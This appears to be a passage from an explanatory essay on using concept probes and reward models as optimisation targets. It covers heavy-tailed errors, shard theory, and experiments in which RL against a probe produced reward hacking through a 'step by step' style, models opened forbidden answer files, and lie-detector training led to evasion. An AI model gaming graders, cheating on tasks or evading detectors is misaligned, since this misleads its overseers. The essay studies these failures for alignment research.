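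Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, which are networks trained to predict human ratings. Most of the scores they sampled looked roughly normally distributed. They also used a faster version of GCG to search for high-scoring text. A model that used the best text they found in 1% of its outputs would raise its average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. This is some evidence against heavy tails, but the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible texts.

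Converting a probe's score into a probability bounds it, which would prevent this particular failure. But the favourable theorems also require the error to be independent of V, which Kwa and colleagues consider unrealistic. In one of their examples, V is standard normal, and the error averages zero for every V, with a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. The error has no heavy tail, yet nearly all the highest scores come from plans with V between −1 and 1, so even very strict selection can't raise the average V above about 1.

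They think this kind of dependence may explain why Leo Gao and colleagues earlier saw true performance fall as they optimised harder against small reward models. A probe that rates plans would probably have dependent errors too, because ambitious plans tend to have larger effects and be harder to evaluate.

### The reply from shard theory

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, agrees that a planner that maximises a score will exploit the score's errors, and concludes that nobody should build one. In shard theory, which he helped to develop, a value is a set of learned influences on decisions, each active in certain situations. A person who values candy may think of buying some when hungry, but does not rate every possible plan by how much candy it yields. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely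 hard, and unnatural".

He illustrates the difference with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. One version of the son cares only about what she would rate as hard work. The mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously gives higher ratings to plans that involve him, so the son spends more time near the teacher. As the son gets cleverer, he looks for whatever words or scribbles would produce the highest rating. The other version of the son values hard work itself. He has no reason to choose a plan that fools his own idea of hard work, because he can predict that it wouldn't involve working hard.

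Turner therefore argues that a value doesn't have to be perfect. For example, someone who stops salivating at the word "candy" still values candy. An agent that can think about its own thinking will also avoid lines of thought that are likely to mislead it, because being misled would leave it with less of what it values.

He adds that people usually consider only a few plans at a time, which limits how badly they can be fooled. If all plans are equally good and their estimates have standard normal errors, the best-looking of three plans is overrated by 0.85 on average, and the best-looking of a million by about 4.9.

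Shard theory doesn't support using a probe's direction as the target of a maximising planner. Turner expects that if an agent rates plans by how strongly they activate its own concept of a diamond, the highest-rated plan will activate the concept without producing many diamonds. The closest alternative would be to use the probe during training to help form a value that then guides the agent's decisions.

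One reply from critics of shard theory is that considering only three plans is no protection in itself, because something has to generate them. If a powerful process proposes plans that are already highly optimised, the selection has just moved to an earlier stage.

They also argue that wrong influences are more dangerous than missing ones. Suppose developers train an agent to make diamonds and accidentally reward it for producing pictures of diamonds, or for thinking about "pretty, transparent rocks". It might later fill the universe with clear quartz. Turner's agent would protect its values from corruption, so it would protect these wrong values too.

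Even an agent with a good concept may have reasons to stretch it. For example, an agent that runs many diamond factories might find a process that saves energy but adds impurities. It would then have to decide how impure a diamond can be, and every small saving would give it a reason to accept more impurity. A defender of Turner's view replied that such an agent would look for savings that don't raise this question, or commit in advance to a minimum purity.

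Both sides cite human behavior as evidence. People pursue their values fairly well without defining them in a way that works in every conceivable case, but they also invent destructive ideologies and join cults while sincerely looking for answers. An AI system that does as much thinking as a whole society might come across such ideas as often as the society does. Turner acknowledged that this argument made him think dangerous ideas are more common than he had assumed.

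Turner was also challenged on whether a value would survive as the agent became more capable. In the discussion of Nate Soares's *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, he answers that an agent that makes choices based on the number of diamonds wouldn't adopt a new goal that produces none, though he agrees this could go wrong in several ways.

Turner's argument is convincing about self-deception, but it doesn't address a mismatch between the agent's concept and the intended one. If training gave an agent the concept that the mostly-likelihood probe reads, the agent could avoid every input that fools it and still prefer popular myths to surprising truths. Its builders might not need a concept that survives every possible input, but they would still need one that stays correct in the situations the agent creates while sincerely pursuing it.

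### Probes as training rewards

Reinforcement learning provides a direct test, because it adjusts a model to earn more reward, and the reward can be a probe's score. The training process then does the searching, even if the model has no planner.

Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) ran such a test in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford course project. Their half-billion-parameter model had to combine three or four given numbers into an expression equal to a target. They first trained it with a verifier, a program that checks the arithmetic. A linear probe on the activation at the end of the model's reasoning then predicted whether its answer would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.98 on held-out problems.

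Next, they made the probe's estimated probability the only reward and used the verifier just to keep track of the results. Run A started from the verifier-trained model and run B from an earlier version. The table shows average scores:

| Training step | Run A: probe | Run A: verifier | Run B: probe | Run B: verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.452 | 0.572 | 0.471 | 0.298 |
| 30 | 0.553 | 0.525 | 0.925 | 0.207 |
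| 60 | 0.947 | 0.385 | 0.990 | 0.203 |
| 99 | 0.991 | 0.321 | 0.990 | 0.166 |

In run A, the two scores stayed close for about 30 steps, so an early check would have found little wrong. By the end, the probe scored the answers as almost certainly correct, though most were wrong.

The probe had learned to detect a correlate of correctness, a methodical style with phrases such as "step by step". In the verifier-trained model's answers, this style had a correlation of 0.32 with correctness. After run B, every answer had the style and the correlation was 0.03. One answer was supposed to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, but gave (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which is 84. A confounder test using wrong answers in a methodical style might have revealed the fault beforehand. Yeung and Ramaswamy suggest fitting the probe to examples that balance style and correctness, but they didn't try it.

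The collapse happened because the probe's errors depended on something that training could easily change. Heavy tails can't explain it, because the reward was a probability between 0 and 1. The result comes from one very small model and one task, and the project didn't repeat this part on its larger model.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports a case in which penalizing a concept direction during training succeeded. A model could earn full reward either by opening a forbidden file that contained the answer or by learning a simple rule. The researchers estimated a direction for cheating from correct and "hacky" solutions to programming tasks, and subtracted a penalty from the reward when the model's activations lay along it. They then tested the models on chess puzzles, which none had trained on, with the best move in another forbidden file. Every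 model trained with the penalty opened the file in at most 0.4% of attempts. Models that used a direction from a frozen copy of the original model solved 71% of the puzzles honestly, and models that used their own direction solved 48% to 60%.

This task was easier in some ways than Yeung and Ramaswamy's experiment, where only the probe rewarded a correct answer. Here the probe supplied only a penalty, the main reward came from getting the answer right, and the model could earn that reward honestly. The chess result is still encouraging because the concept of cheating carried over to a new kind of task.

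*Features as Rewards* (2026) applies the idea to open-ended tasks, where checking each answer takes a lot of resources. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, grades attempts to fix false claims, and probes learn to predict the grades from activations. One probe rates retractions and another rates corrections, because the two need different criteria. The probes provide a training reward that takes little compute, but any mistakes they copy from the grader become part of that reward.

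Results with lie detectors are mixed. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) concludes that training with a detector is safest when it is very accurate and training keeps the model close to an honest reference model.

A probe can also become unreliable when no reward depends on it. Jayabahu cites a study of four models trained with rewards for verified answers. The probes' average AUROC fell to 0.376 outside their original domain, which is worse than guessing.

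### Using a concept with limited optimisation

The probe that failed as a reward worked well for choosing among finished answers. Yeung and Ramaswamy had the verifier-trained model answer each problem 16 times and kept the answer with the highest probe score, which raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. When they accepted only answers that scored above a threshold, which about half the problems reached, 98% of the accepted answers were correct. The model did not change, so its answers still resembled those they had fitted the probe on.

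They also tried two ways of combining the probe with the verifier during training. One multiplied the two scores, so a wrong answer could earn a reward of at most 0.1, whatever the probe's output. The other generated eight answers to each problem and trained only on the four with the highest probe scores, using the verifier's score as the reward. Neither caused a collapse. Accuracy was 61.1% and 59.8%, compared with 58.3% for the verifier alone, and these differences could be due to chance. Both methods need a verifier, though, and nobody has one for honesty or for what a user intends.

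Without a verifier, a developer can limit the number of plans the probe selects from. If the probe is wrong about a share ε of the plans that a model proposes, the chance that it is wrong about the best-scoring of n plans is at most nε. The earlier 3,000 random tests without an error bounded ε at 0.1%, so this chance is at most 1.6% for the best of 16 plans. For the best of a million, the bound exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing.

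Quantilisation uses the same principle. The agent picks a plan at random from the top-scoring fraction q instead of taking the highest-scoring one. If a fraction ε of all plans is misjudged, the chance of picking a misjudged plan is at most ε/q, which is 10% when q = 1% and ε = 0.1%. Both bounds hold only if the plans come from the same source as the test cases. A conservative concept would instead exclude unusual plans.

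Satisficing, in which the agent accepts any plan above a fixed score, gives less protection. Kwa and colleagues' theorems apply to a random choice among the acceptable plans, so a very high threshold gains nothing when errors are heavy-tailed. Capping the score doesn't solve this, because many bad plans may also reach the cap.

Turner doubts that quantilisation would be enough for ambitious goals, because someone has to choose a source of plans and a fraction q so that most plans in the top q are good. If the model proposes a good enough plan only once in a million attempts, q has to be about one in a million, and the bound from 3,000 tests is useless.
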